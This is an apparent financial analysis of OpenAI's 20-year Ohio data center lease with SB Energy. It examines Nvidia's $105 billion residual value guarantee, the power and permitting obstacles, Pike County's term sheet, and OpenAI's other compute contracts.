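# Can OpenAI Pay for Its 20-Year Ohio Data Center Lease?

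## The Ohio campus, the companies and the lease

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus is a planned complex of AI data centers in Pike County, in rural southern Ohio. On 17 August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it would rent about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there for 20 years. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Developers measure data centers by electricity because power, more than floor space, limits how many chips a building can run. SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is to build the data centers and lease them to OpenAI. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is to supply the hardware and has promised to cover part of SB Energy's losses if OpenAI defaults.

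When it announced the deal, OpenAI (2026) said it would pay the rent with revenue from a much larger business and new money from investors. Much of that growth has not happened yet, and OpenAI has not yet found the investors. Whether it can pay therefore depends on how large the bill becomes, when it is due, and who else guarantees it.

### The site

Part of the campus is federal land, the site of the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant. The plant enriched uranium for the US military and for commercial reactors for decades (Forster, 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*). Contractors are still cleaning up radioactive and other contamination. The site appeals to data center developers because enrichment took a great deal of power, and the transmission lines that served the plant now have spare capacity.

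The first buildings may well go up outside the fence, however. SB Energy told federal permitting officials, in its *FAST 41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, that the complex would occupy about 2,700 acres of adjoining private land. Its first application to Ohio's environmental regulator covered a little over 1,000 of those acres. By November it had cut that to fewer than 500, partly to avoid a cultural site. The company told Forster that the application leaves out some of its projects and that the full plan stands. If so, the application does not show where most of the campus will go.

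### The parties and their stakes in one another

SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers. Its responsibility ends at the rack, the metal frame that holds the servers. Customers supply their own servers and chips, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), which summarizes the company's stock market filing. So the rent covers the site, its electricity supply and the buildings, which the industry calls "land, power and shell." The chips cost extra, and at this campus they must all be Nvidia's.

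The landlord, SB Energy, is new to the data center business. It began in 2019 as a renewable energy developer, and in June 2026 its operating assets were about 2.2 GW of solar and battery projects, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). It had no data centers in operation then, but it is building two in Texas, a small one for SoftBank and a larger one in Milam County for OpenAI.

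OpenAI is also a shareholder in its landlord. In January 2026, when it signed the Texas lease, OpenAI (2026) announced that it and SoftBank were each investing $500 million in SB Energy. OpenAI also holds about 4 million warrants, which are rights to acquire shares on agreed terms. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*, some vest when SB Energy goes public and others as its market value passes set levels. SB Energy has promised to buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services through 2028. The warrants could help OpenAI pay its large future bills, but they would probably lose value just when it was struggling to pay, because much of SB Energy's value depends on OpenAI's leases.

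Nvidia has paid $1.5 billion in advance for shares in SB Energy, at 10% below the price the company eventually sets for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of stock to the public. Nvidia has agreed to buy another $1.5 billion of shares alongside the offering. This second agreement lapses if the purchase has not closed by 15 May 2027, according to *Route 23, Ohio*, by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026).

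Critics call arrangements like this circular financing, because the supplier funds or guarantees a customer that buys its products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the label, and Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* quotes his reason: "OpenAI will pay the lease." That is true as long as OpenAI pays, but it does not fully answer the objection that Nvidia is lending its credit to a project that will buy only Nvidia's chips.

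### Ten gigawatts and eight

Descriptions of the campus use two power figures, sometimes in the same document. At least 10 GW of new generation will yield 8 GW of computing capacity (Nvidia, 2026). The second figure is lower because cooling, power conversion and other building needs use some of the electricity, and because the campus needs some generating capacity in reserve. Power that reaches the computers is measured in IT-gigawatts (IT-GW), and the lease is for about 8 IT-GW.

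According to a county fact sheet quoted in Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026), OpenAI is leasing "the majority" of 10 GW of compute capacity. That makes the lease look smaller than it is because it mixes units. Measured in IT-GW, OpenAI is leasing essentially all of the capacity, so there is no second large tenant whose rent could support the project if OpenAI's rent did not.

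Nvidia guarantees only an initial 4.25 of the 8 IT-GW, with its payments capped at $105 billion, and holds an option on the other 3.75. The capacity was probably split by whole buildings. OpenAI signed 17 separate leases in August, according to TechRepublic, and the contracted total in SB Energy's filing is 8,024 megawatts (MW), or exactly 472 MW for each of 17 buildings. Nine such buildings come to 4.25 IT-GW, and the other eight to just under 3.8. If that inference is right, "the lease" is really 17 leases, and Nvidia guarantees about half of them.

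### The timetable, and progress by December 2026

The talks over the campus were first reported in June 2026, and the companies announced their agreement in August. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028 and the last of the capacity in 2032. It will start paying for capacity only as SB Energy finishes it and makes it available, so it owes no rent on the campus for 2027 and will at first owe rent on about a tenth of the total. A construction delay would also delay the rent, but OpenAI would then have to find the computing power elsewhere.

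Some delay looks likely. Satellite images taken between 27 October and 10 November showed cleared land near the first two building footprints but no foundations, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A company spokesperson told Forster in mid-November that grading was beginning on a limited area and that construction of the first 800 MW phase would start before the end of the year.

SB Energy still needs state and federal permission to fill streams and wetlands. The work would affect 14 streams and 18 wetlands, according to Salley (2026) in *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits*. The US Army Corps of Engineers is handling the federal permit under FAST-41, a program that coordinates reviews of large projects and publishes their deadlines without waiving any environmental law. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that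 key parts of the review were originally due in late December 2026. In late September, however, federal officials gave notice that the Corps' permit would be late because SB Energy had redrawn the project area.

SB Energy has not yet raised most of the money either. It filed for its IPO on 1 September and amended the filing on 19 November. Between those dates, The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the company might wait until the new year. Even a successful IPO would cover only a small part of the planned spending. Latitude Media gives the reported target as $5 billion to $7 billion, while SB Energy puts the capital spending on its contracted projects at $176 billion over roughly six years.

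### The power supply and who funds it

The first 800 MW can run largely on existing lines owned by AEP Ohio, the local utility. All later phases depend on new power plants and transmission. The plan calls for about 9.2 GW of gas-fired generation, costing roughly $33 billion, and at least $4.2 billion of grid work. SB Energy has committed to pay for the grid work so that the cost doesn't fall on AEP's other customers.

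The gas plants are the weak point because Japan's political commitment to fund them has not yet become a contract with the developer. US officials say Japan is funding the plants under the two countries' 2025 trade and investment deal, Axios reports. According to the August press release, SB Energy and SoftBank would build the generation themselves. But in its filing, which Cape Fear Advisors and Latitude Media quote at length, SB Energy says it does not expect to own or operate the plants. A SoftBank affiliate is developing them for a vehicle that the US Department of Commerce and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation would own jointly. The money is to come from commitments "subject to political and budgetary processes", and SB Energy has signed no agreement, binding or otherwise, with any government body on funding, building, owning or running the plants. Companies face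 legal liability for what they tell investors in such a filing, so it deserves more weight than the press release.

Regulatory approval is also at an early stage. Portsmouth Gas DevCo has applied to Ohio's power siting board to build a first plant of 1.77 GW, with hearings due on 10 December and 6 January. Its second plant, of 5 GW, was still at the pre-application stage in mid-November, and nobody had yet applied to build the gas pipeline. The transmission line is further along. AEP Ohio plans about 50 miles of line at 765 kilovolts, the voltage utilities reserve for moving bulk power between regions, and the parties to the siting case filed a settlement on 3 November.

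The supply of turbines is also uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors reports that on 10 November SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge to withdraw from reservations of power equipment. Nine days later, SB Energy still claimed in its amended filing that it had access to turbine reservations that meet its schedule. Both can be true if SoftBank gave up only equipment it did not need for Ohio. But if the gas plants are delayed by some years, the campus may stay close to its first 800 MW for that long, and OpenAI's rent would stay correspondingly low.

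### The county's term sheet

Pike County has been negotiating payments from the developer, SB Energy. On 18 November its commissioners approved a summary of terms, which Pike County (2026) published for comment. The terms provide for up to 17 data center buildings, each exempt from property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would make payments in lieu of taxes worth $1.5 billion if it builds all 17. It would owe $120 million of this between signing and September 2029, whether or not any building was running. The rest would accrue at about $5.4 million a year for each operating building, or $92 million a year for all 17.

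Two further items bring the package to between $3 billion and $4 billion: $300 million for local governments and a community foundation, and a guaranteed minimum of local sales tax worth $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion, which still depends on SB Energy's talks with the state. None of this is binding yet. *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) quotes a recording of the meeting in which the county's lawyer told the commissioners that there would be no money "until we sign the definitive agreement". The document defines "the Company" to include tenants as well as SB Energy, so it is unclear how much of the cost might reach OpenAI, but the sums are small compared with the cost of the campus.

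SB Energy would pay the $300 million in three instalments of $100 million, one within 30 days of closing the construction financing for each of the first, third and fifth buildings. Evidently both sides expect the developer to raise its money one building at a time, which means it must persuade lenders repeatedly over several years.

### Borrowing against a lease

SB Energy will have to raise most of the money to build the campus from outside, presumably much of it from lenders. At the end of September, the company had just under $1 billion of unrestricted cash and $4.6 billion of debt, according to Quartr. Ohio accounts for 8.0 of the 8.8 IT-GW it has under contract.

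A lender financing an unfinished data center in Pike County relies mainly on the tenant's future rent. The tenant promises fixed payments for 20 years, and the developer pledges them to the lender in return for a construction loan that the payments can repay with interest. The building is also security, but a data center of this size is worth much less without a tenant able to use it.

The tenant's creditworthiness therefore determines both the interest rate and the size of the loan. Suppose a building earns $1 billion a year after running costs. Over 20 years, that will repay a loan of about $11.5 billion at 6 percent interest, but only about $9.1 billion at 9 percent. If lenders charge the higher rate because they doubt the tenant, the developer has to find the other $2.4 billion elsewhere or charge a higher rent, which makes default more likely. Some lenders will not lend at any interest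 rate. Many pension funds and insurers, which supply much of the world's 20-year lending, want an investment-grade rating, which means a rating agency judges the borrower unlikely to default.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, SB Energy may terminate the Ohio leases if the credit support they require does not arrive by set deadlines. The landlord evidently wanted more than OpenAI's own commitment to pay. Nvidia has supplied that support for the first 4.25 IT-GW, but so far it has kept only the right to do so for the remaining 3.75 IT-GW.

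## What the lease guarantee says

OpenAI's lease is not public. Most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from Nvidia, which had to tell its shareholders about the guarantee. Nvidia outlined the guarantee on 17 August in a Form 8-K, the notice that US companies file after a significant event. Nvidia (2026) then attached the guarantee contract, titled "Form of Residual Value Guaranty", to its quarterly report of 26 August.

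The contract is a template with the date and the landlord's name left blank, because each lease has its own guarantee. According to the quarterly report, the first 4.25 IT-GW covers nine data centers, which is consistent with nine buildings of 472 MW each. Nvidia redacted most of the numbers and several whole clauses, so parts of the account below are inference.

By November, Nvidia's guarantees to all its partners had grown by $9.5 billion to $118 billion, but the Ohio share was still $105 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Nvidia had paid nothing under any of the guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The Ohio arrangement is still untested, because none of the buildings exists yet.

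### Who has promised what

A residual value guarantee is a promise to pay an asset's owner the shortfall if the tenant defaults and the asset then brings in less than an agreed minimum. Here the asset is a finished data center, and a schedule sets the minimum, called the guaranteed minimum value, for each building.

The tenant is an affiliate of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that runs OpenAI's business. Companies often sign leases through affiliates that own very little, so landlords tend to ask for a guarantee from a parent company. The tenant's parent has guaranteed SB Energy, the landlord, everything the tenant owes under the lease. Nvidia redacted the parent's name, but it is presumably OpenAI Group PBC. If it were an intermediate holding company without ChatGPT's revenue, the guarantee would be worth much less.

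SB Energy also acts through subsidiaries. One owns the building and leases it to OpenAI, and another buys the electricity and commits to the grid upgrades. OpenAI's lease payments appear to cover these power and transmission costs as well as the building. The two subsidiaries agreed to sign their contracts "if and only if" Nvidia signed the guarantee.

### From a missed payment to a claim on Nvidia

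If OpenAI's affiliate misses a payment on one building, SB Energy must notify both the tenant and Nvidia. Nvidia may then pay the arrears, though it has no duty to at this stage, and SB Energy must accept the money as if it had come from OpenAI. The lease sets the time allowed to make up the missed payment. If Nvidia receives its notice later than the tenant does, its deadline is extended by the number of days lost.

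If nobody pays in time, the missed payment becomes a "monetary default". A monetary default or the tenant's insolvency is a trigger event for the guarantee only if SB Energy has the right to terminate the lease and intends to do so. SB Energy does not have to send a termination notice first. That is probably to allow for a bankruptcy, because US law generally stops a landlord from ending a bankrupt tenant's lease without the court's permission. On the published terms, SB Energy would have no claim on Nvidia for a breach of the lease that involves neither unpaid bills nor insolvency.

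SB Energy then sends Nvidia a formal notice, and Nvidia has a set period to verify that a trigger event has occurred. It must pay certain charges that fall due in the meantime. SB Energy may not act against the tenant before it has sent the notice, and may not end the lease until Nvidia has had its chance to choose what happens next. Nvidia can:

- take over the lease, or name another company to do so;
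- have SB Energy look for a replacement tenant;
- have SB Energy put the property up for sale;
- let the lease end;
- put off the decision for up to a year, paying certain costs while it waits.

The guarantee's published text sets no order for reletting the site, selling it or turning to Nvidia, and it leaves the choice to Nvidia. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* instead describes a fixed order, in which SB Energy tries to relet the site at the same price, then to sell it, and only then turns to Nvidia. The detailed terms for reletting and sale are all redacted and could well impose such an order. One unredacted phrase suggests that SB Energy can sometimes choose reletting itself.

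The right to take over the lease could be valuable to Nvidia. As the tenant, it would owe no shortfall payment and could use the building or pass it to a customer. Because each building has its own guarantee, Nvidia could presumably keep the buildings it had a use for and give up the rest.

While this goes on, SB Energy must cover the running costs from the security deposit it holds. It may also have a debt service reserve account, which is cash set aside to keep up loan payments when income stops. It must use up both before it asks Nvidia for the running costs, and after a trigger event it may not spend the deposit on anything else. For a period of unknown length, Nvidia generally owes none of these costs, so SB Energy must find the money itself if the deposit and the reserve run out. A lender would want to know how long that period is, because a developer with under $1 billion of free cash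 could not pay the running costs of several empty buildings for long.

As long as Nvidia is up to date with certain payments, SB Energy can enforce the guarantee only while it is also pursuing its claim against OpenAI, the tenant's parent, and claiming on any insurance against lost rent. Each dollar it collects reduces the maximum Nvidia can owe by a dollar, and anything that arrives after Nvidia has paid goes to Nvidia. Once Nvidia has paid the shortfall and any outstanding costs, it has no further liability for that building.

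### How much Nvidia would pay

The 8-K describes the payment as "generally" the gap between a lease's guaranteed minimum value and what SB Energy recovers from a new lease or a sale. Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026) quotes the passage. The exact formula is redacted.

In a hypothetical example, one building has a guaranteed minimum value of $10 billion, close to the $11.7 billion each building would have if $105 billion were split evenly among nine. OpenAI defaults, and SB Energy looks for another tenant or a buyer.

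| SB Energy recovers | Nvidia pays |
| --- | --- |
| $10 billion | nothing |
| $7 billion | $3 billion |
| nothing | $10 billion |

The amount SB Energy has "recovered" is harder to calculate than the table suggests. After a sale, it is the cash price less transaction costs, up to a limit. After a reletting, the money arrives over many years, and the contract includes a discount rate, presumably to convert future rent into today's value. Nvidia redacted that rate. If a new tenant agreed to pay $770 million a year for 15 years, the lease would be worth $7.0 billion at a 7 percent rate, and Nvidia would owe $3.0 billion. At 10 percent, the lease would be worth $5.9 billion, and Nvidia would owe $4.1 billion.

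Money from OpenAI's parent can also reduce what Nvidia owes. Suppose Nvidia's maximum liability for the building starts at $10 billion, and the parent pays SB Energy $1 billion before Nvidia pays anything. The maximum falls to $9 billion, which saves Nvidia $1 billion if the building brings in nothing. But if the building brings in $7 billion, Nvidia owes $3 billion under either maximum, unless the redacted formula also deducts the parent's payment.

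The amount at stake therefore depends mostly on how much the buildings would fetch after OpenAI failed. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* argues that another user would take them, because so many cloud companies, AI labs and other businesses already use Nvidia's chips. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) replies that OpenAI's insolvency would probably coincide with weak demand for AI computing and nervous lenders, so Nvidia would recover the least when it most needed the money. It adds that nobody has yet had to find a new tenant for a purpose-built AI campus of several gigawatts.

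Demand for the campus would depend largely on why OpenAI failed. If it had lost its customers to a rival, the rival might want the campus. If demand for AI had fallen short across the industry, nine enormous buildings in rural Ohio would come onto the market at about the same time, since the parent's insolvency would probably put all nine leases in default. The cap seems to me to be sized for the second case, in which the bottom row of the table is closer to the truth than the top row.

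Nvidia's terms could make it harder to find a new tenant. With limited exceptions, only Nvidia's chips may run at the site for at least 20 years from the start of each lease. Google and Amazon, two of the few companies that could fill such a site, design their own AI chips. Nvidia could waive the restriction to avoid a large payment, but it would give up part of what it got for the guarantee.

### Buildings or rent?

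Nvidia says it has guaranteed "defined portions of lease and power payments" and made a residual value commitment. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, Rooprai and Bautzer's report for Reuters, follows this description. The title of The Next Web's article reflects a common, narrower reading of the deal, that Nvidia has guaranteed the buildings and not the rent.

The contract supports Nvidia's version. Besides the shortfall payment, Nvidia can owe some of the costs that come due under the lease while it verifies a default or delays its decision, and possibly for longer. The guaranteed minimum value consists of data center, power and transmission costs, the same costs OpenAI's payments are meant to cover. But the "buildings" reading is right that Nvidia does not have to make OpenAI's payments for the rest of the 20 years. Unless Nvidia takes over the lease, its main obligation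 is a single payment, which a good sale or a good new tenant could reduce to zero.

Nvidia is in effect guaranteeing OpenAI's credit, and the value of the buildings matters only because it determines how much a default would cost. The guarantee expires on the twentieth anniversary of each lease, so if OpenAI paid every bill until then and the buildings were worthless afterward, Nvidia would owe SB Energy nothing. Nor would Nvidia owe anything if the buildings lost half their value in year five while OpenAI kept paying. The comparison with a car lease, which The Next Web also makes, is more misleading because a residual value guarantee on a car typically pays out at the end of an ordinary lease, if the car is worth less than forecast.

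### The limits of the cover

The nine guarantees share a $105 billion cap, or about $24.7 billion per IT-GW. SB Energy plans capital spending of about $20 billion per IT-GW, on average, across everything it has under contract. On this rough comparison, the guarantees could cover the whole cost of constructing the first nine buildings. Nvidia, however, tells investors that they do not cover "the full cost of the site". Both can be true, because the guaranteed amounts also include power and transmission costs, and the full cost of the site may include power plants and chips that SB Energy is not buying.

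The guarantee for each building has its own limit, but some of the running costs that Nvidia might pay do not count toward it. The contract also mentions an exception to the limit, but Nvidia redacted the clause that contains it. If Nvidia chose to take over a lease, it would owe the tenant's payments directly rather than as guarantor. The terms for that are also redacted, so it is unclear whether those payments would count toward the $105 billion.

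The cover starts late. Each guarantee generally takes effect only when its lease commences. Nvidia expects the first building to enter service in its fiscal year 2029, which begins around February 2028, and Nvidia gives 2028 to 2030 for the whole group. If OpenAI became insolvent in 2027, SB Energy and its construction lenders would apparently bear the loss on anything half-built. (One redacted exception, and a defined but unexplained payment for termination before a building is ready, leave some doubt about this.)

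Even after a lease has commenced, Nvidia owes no shortfall payment until the building meets the "ready for service" conditions, which are set out in an unpublished attachment to the lease. Nvidia judges whether the building meets them, and SB Energy can dispute that judgment. If OpenAI drops out before then, SB Energy could finish the building as though Nvidia were the tenant and then make its claim, but it would first have to find the money to finish. If SB Energy decided that finishing made no economic sense, it and Nvidia could agree to abandon the building, and the guarantee would end.

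The guarantee protects lenders if the building is finished but no one is paying for it, and does not cover the permit delays and missing gas plants that now threaten the timetable.

Nvidia's exposure on each building then falls over the 20 years as OpenAI pays, but how fast is unknown. If a guaranteed minimum value of $10 billion fell in a straight line, $5 billion would remain after ten years. If it followed the balance of a 20-year loan at 6 percent, about $6.4 billion would remain, because early loan payments go mostly toward interest. Total exposure should be highest around 2030, when the ninth building is due. It may not quite reach $105 billion, since exposure on the earliest buildings will probably have started to fall by then.

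If Nvidia used its option on the other 3.75 IT-GW, the cap would rise by roughly $93 billion at the same rate per gigawatt.

Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's lease would end early and automatically if the tenant or its parent earned a high enough credit rating. It would also end automatically if OpenAI gave SB Energy a letter of credit, a bank guarantee or a surety bond from a sufficiently strong institution, or if a replacement tenant with a high enough rating took over. Universal Asset Owners describes the arrangement as Nvidia lending its balance sheet to OpenAI until the market no longer requires it.

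The guarantee is weak for the lenders because no published clause restores it if OpenAI later loses its investment-grade rating. AI companies' fortunes change quickly, and OpenAI could earn the rating in a good year early in the 2030s, release Nvidia, and be downgraded two years later with most of the 20-year lease remaining. SB Energy would then have only OpenAI's own promises. Three of the nine events that end the guarantee are redacted. One of them might address this risk, but a list of reasons to release Nvidia seems unlikely to include protection for the landlord.

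### OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia

According to the 8-K, as Universal Asset Owners quotes it, OpenAI must repay Nvidia "any and all amounts actually paid" under the guarantees. State of AI dismisses this as a loop, because Nvidia pays only when OpenAI has failed to, so OpenAI would owe the reimbursement just when it had shown that it could not pay. This is a good objection to the view that the promise makes Nvidia's risk small. Nvidia concedes in its quarterly report that it "may not recover amounts promptly or in full".

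But OpenAI could stop paying for the Ohio campus while still solvent, so the argument goes too far in equating non-payment with insolvency. OpenAI might no longer want the campus if new chips needed less power, for example, or if cheaper capacity became available elsewhere. It could then be tempted to walk away and leave Nvidia with part of the bill, but the promise to reimburse Nvidia means it would gain little by doing so. Removing that temptation is probably the most useful thing the promise does, and it works best when OpenAI has the money to reimburse Nvidia.

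The promise could also have value after a temporary default. If a late funding round left OpenAI short of cash, Nvidia could cover the missed payments or put off its decision for up to a year, and OpenAI could repay it once the money came in. The promise would then work much like a short loan from Nvidia.

In a bankruptcy, Nvidia would probably be one creditor among many, as it has disclosed no collateral for the promise. If it had paid $3 billion on a building and creditors received 30 cents on the dollar, it would get back $900 million. It might also have to wait, because it has agreed to rank its claims against the tenant behind the landlord's. US bankruptcy law limits a landlord's claim for the lost years of a terminated lease to at most three years' rent, plus arrears. That makes OpenAI's 20-year promise weaker in a bankruptcy than it looks, and Nvidia's guarantee more important to SB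 Energy. It is uncertain how far the same limit would reduce Nvidia's claim for reimbursement.

Nvidia's two filings describe the promise slightly differently. The 8-K refers to all amounts paid, while the quarterly report refers to reimbursement for "certain losses". The promise itself is unpublished. The guarantee mentions a letter agreement between Nvidia and a party whose name is redacted, and the promise may be in that agreement.

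Nvidia's guarantee reduces the landlord's risk, but it does not make the Ohio campus any cheaper for OpenAI. OpenAI still owes the rent and, whatever the exact wording of its promise, must repay Nvidia for any part Nvidia covers.

### What remains unpublished

On the day after the 8-K, Universal Asset Owners advised investors to wait for the full contract, on the grounds that the guaranteed minimum values and the required credit rating "are the whole risk". When Nvidia filed the contract eight days later, it had left out the schedule of values and redacted the rating. The main gaps are these:

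| Unpublished term | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| Rent and other charges under the lease | OpenAI's yearly bill, for which there are only estimates |
| Schedule of guaranteed minimum values | The most Nvidia could owe on each building, year by year |
| Loss formula and discount rate | How much of a new lease or sale counts as a recovery |
| Required credit rating | When SB Energy would have to rely on OpenAI alone |
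| Size of the security deposit | How long SB Energy could cover costs after a default |
| Notice, cure and verification periods | How soon a missed payment could become a claim on Nvidia |
| Terms for reletting and sale | Whether SB Energy must accept a lower rent or price |
| OpenAI's rights to end the lease | How firm the 20-year commitment is |

The contract also defines a rate of return on the landlord's own investment, but no published clause uses it. A redacted clause presumably does, and it may affect how the companies share the proceeds of a sale or a new lease.

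OpenAI's rights to end the lease may matter most to the question of whether it can pay. It evidently has some, because the first listed event that ends Nvidia's guarantee is the tenant terminating the lease in accordance with its terms. If OpenAI used such a right, SB Energy would lose its tenant and its guarantor on the same day. Lenders would be unlikely to finance a building for 20 years if OpenAI could leave whenever it liked, so the rights are probably narrow or come with a fee large enough to repay most of the debt.

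One common narrow right lets a tenant out of a lease when the landlord delivers the building too late. If OpenAI has that right, the delays in Ohio might let it drop some of the later buildings without defaulting if it could not afford them or no longer needed them. The "20-year lease on 8 gigawatts" would then firmly commit OpenAI only to the buildings that SB Energy finished on time.

OpenAI could also try to renegotiate the lease. For the first nine buildings, both SB Energy and Nvidia would have to agree, because the guarantee forbids changes to the lease without Nvidia's written consent. Nvidia might well consent if the alternative were an empty building and a payment of several billion dollars, since a lower rent from OpenAI could cost all three companies less.

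## OpenAI's other compute commitments

OpenAI will have to pay the Ohio rent from the same revenue and investor money it needs to pay at least seven other suppliers. As a private company, it publishes no list of its compute commitments. These are its announced or signed deals to buy or rent computing capacity, whether binding, conditional or optional. Most of the evidence comes from the suppliers, which must disclose large contracts to their shareholders but often don't name the customer.

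AIStockWire, a small newsletter on AI stocks, counted $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts for computing power in mid-November, taking each contract at face value (*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion*, 2026). Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon account for $688 billion of that, and CoreWeave and Cerebras for the other $42.4 billion. CoreWeave is an AI cloud, a company that rents out AI chips, often bought with debt. Cerebras designs its own AI chips and runs them for customers.

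A Chinese news report, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026), gives matching figures from Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein: about $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft, $138 billion for Amazon and at most $22.4 billion for CoreWeave. Subtracting CoreWeave's share from AIStockWire's $42.4 billion leaves about $20 billion for Cerebras.

The table also includes OpenAI's chip agreements with AMD and Broadcom and its two leases with SB Energy. Any capacities or start dates listed for cloud and chip suppliers generally come from the companies' own announcements.

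| Supplier | Amount | Capacity | Term and start | How firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle (cloud service) | About $300 billion | About 4.5 GW | Five years; some capacity already running | Signed; cancellation terms undisclosed |
| Microsoft (cloud service) | $250 billion | No total published | Probably five to eight years; agreed October 2025 | Signed; cancellation terms undisclosed |
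| Amazon (cloud service) | $138 billion | No total published | Seven to eight years; began November 2025 | Signed; cancellation terms undisclosed |
| CoreWeave (cloud service) | Up to $22.4 billion | No total published | Several contracts, signed during 2025 | Partly cancelable; the amount is a maximum |
| Cerebras (cloud service) | About $20 billion | 750 MW when first announced | In stages from 2026 | Partly cancelable |
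| AMD (chips) | No price announced | 6 GW | Several years; first 1 GW due in late 2026 | Signed; purchases come in stages |
| Broadcom (chips) | No price announced | 10 GW | Late 2026 to the end of 2029 | A term sheet when announced in October 2025 |
| SB Energy, Texas (lease) | Roughly $37 billion | 0.75 IT-GW | Signed January 2026; under construction | Signed; depends on delivery |
| SB Energy, Ohio (lease) | Roughly $390 billion | 8.0 IT-GW | 20 years; first capacity 2028, last 2032 | Signed; depends on delivery, permits and financing |

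The two lease amounts are estimates. Latitude Media reports that data centers make up $430 billion of SB Energy's backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts. SoftBank's lease on the small Texas site accounts for only about $2.5 billion of that, according to the company filing quoted in *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (Haaland, 2026). OpenAI's leases must account for nearly all the rest. Splitting that remainder in proportion to each site's computing capacity gives about $390 billion for Ohio and $37 billion for Milam County, assuming both leases have the same length and rent per gigawatt.

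Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Adding It Up* that SB Energy calls its backlog "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions". SB Energy expected to book only about $1 billion of it within 24 months.

The reported sizes of the Milam County lease also differ. OpenAI announced 1.2 GW, while Quartr gives 753 MW of computing capacity. The first figure is about 1.6 times the second, well above Ohio's ratio of ten to eight, so SB Energy may have counted only part of the site.

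### Changes since the announcements

The largest known revision to these contracts came in February 2026, when OpenAI and Amazon added $100 billion to the $38 billion contract they had announced in November 2025. AIStockWire still counted all five cloud contracts at face value in November 2026.

Investors have worried about whether Oracle, an OpenAI supplier, could raise enough money to build what it had promised (Scott, 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*). Oracle responded on 20 November, after selling $20 billion of debt and shares, that it had secured all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). It described its campus at Abilene, Texas, as nearly complete and expected to hand over Nvidia equipment at a second Texas campus, Shackelford, within weeks.

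If Oracle is right, it is unlikely to fall so far short on construction that OpenAI avoids much of this bill. Oracle did not address whether OpenAI could pay, but it forecast more than $30 billion of free cash flow in its fiscal year 2029, which presumably depends on OpenAI paying.

OpenAI's payments to Oracle should become large shortly before the Ohio campus opens. In a June 2025 filing, quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up*, Oracle told investors that one contract with an unnamed customer would bring in over $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027. The customer is presumably OpenAI, although OpenAI's $300 billion, five-year contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year. The payments may start at the lower level and rise, or the companies may have enlarged the contract after June 2025.

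Oracle also depends on OpenAI. Oracle (2026) reported $664 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of August. If all $300 billion of the OpenAI contract was still outstanding, it made up about 45 percent of that total. Oracle would therefore have good reason to accept later or lower payments if OpenAI had trouble paying.

The chip agreements look less firm than the cloud contracts. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, gave OpenAI rights to AMD shares that vest as OpenAI takes delivery of more chips. AMD would have had less reason to offer this reward if OpenAI were already bound to buy all 6 GW. Broadcom is helping OpenAI design its own chips. The companies announced that project based on a term sheet, which usually outlines a deal before the binding contract.

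### How much OpenAI could cancel

AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for the $688 billion of contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, including in the suppliers' filings and the companies' announcements. It warns that this does not mean the contracts can be canceled.

The contracts of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, give some indication of OpenAI's terms. Anthropic had to disclose its terms when it filed for an IPO. AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion in non-cancelable contracts, including deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft under which Anthropic pays a minimum whether or not it uses the computing power. Anthropic can still end any of those three deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. It can also drop parts of the Microsoft deal that are delivered too late or not at all.

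Microsoft and Amazon also supply OpenAI. If they spent heavily on capacity for OpenAI, they probably asked for similar minimum payments. I would therefore treat most of the $688 billion as binding once the capacity exists, though only OpenAI's own filing could confirm whether it is.

### Nvidia's 12 and 16 gigawatts

When it announced the Ohio guarantee in August, Nvidia put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 GW of Nvidia computing equipment through 2030. If Nvidia takes up its option to support the rest of the Ohio campus, the figure rises to about 16 GW. Nvidia said the opportunity "at these levels" was worth roughly $600 billion.

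The 12 GW evidently includes the first 4.25 GW in Ohio, because the other 3.75 GW, which the option covers, almost exactly equals the increase. That leaves about 7.75 GW of Nvidia equipment at other sites, much of it presumably in data centers that Oracle, Microsoft and other cloud companies run for OpenAI.

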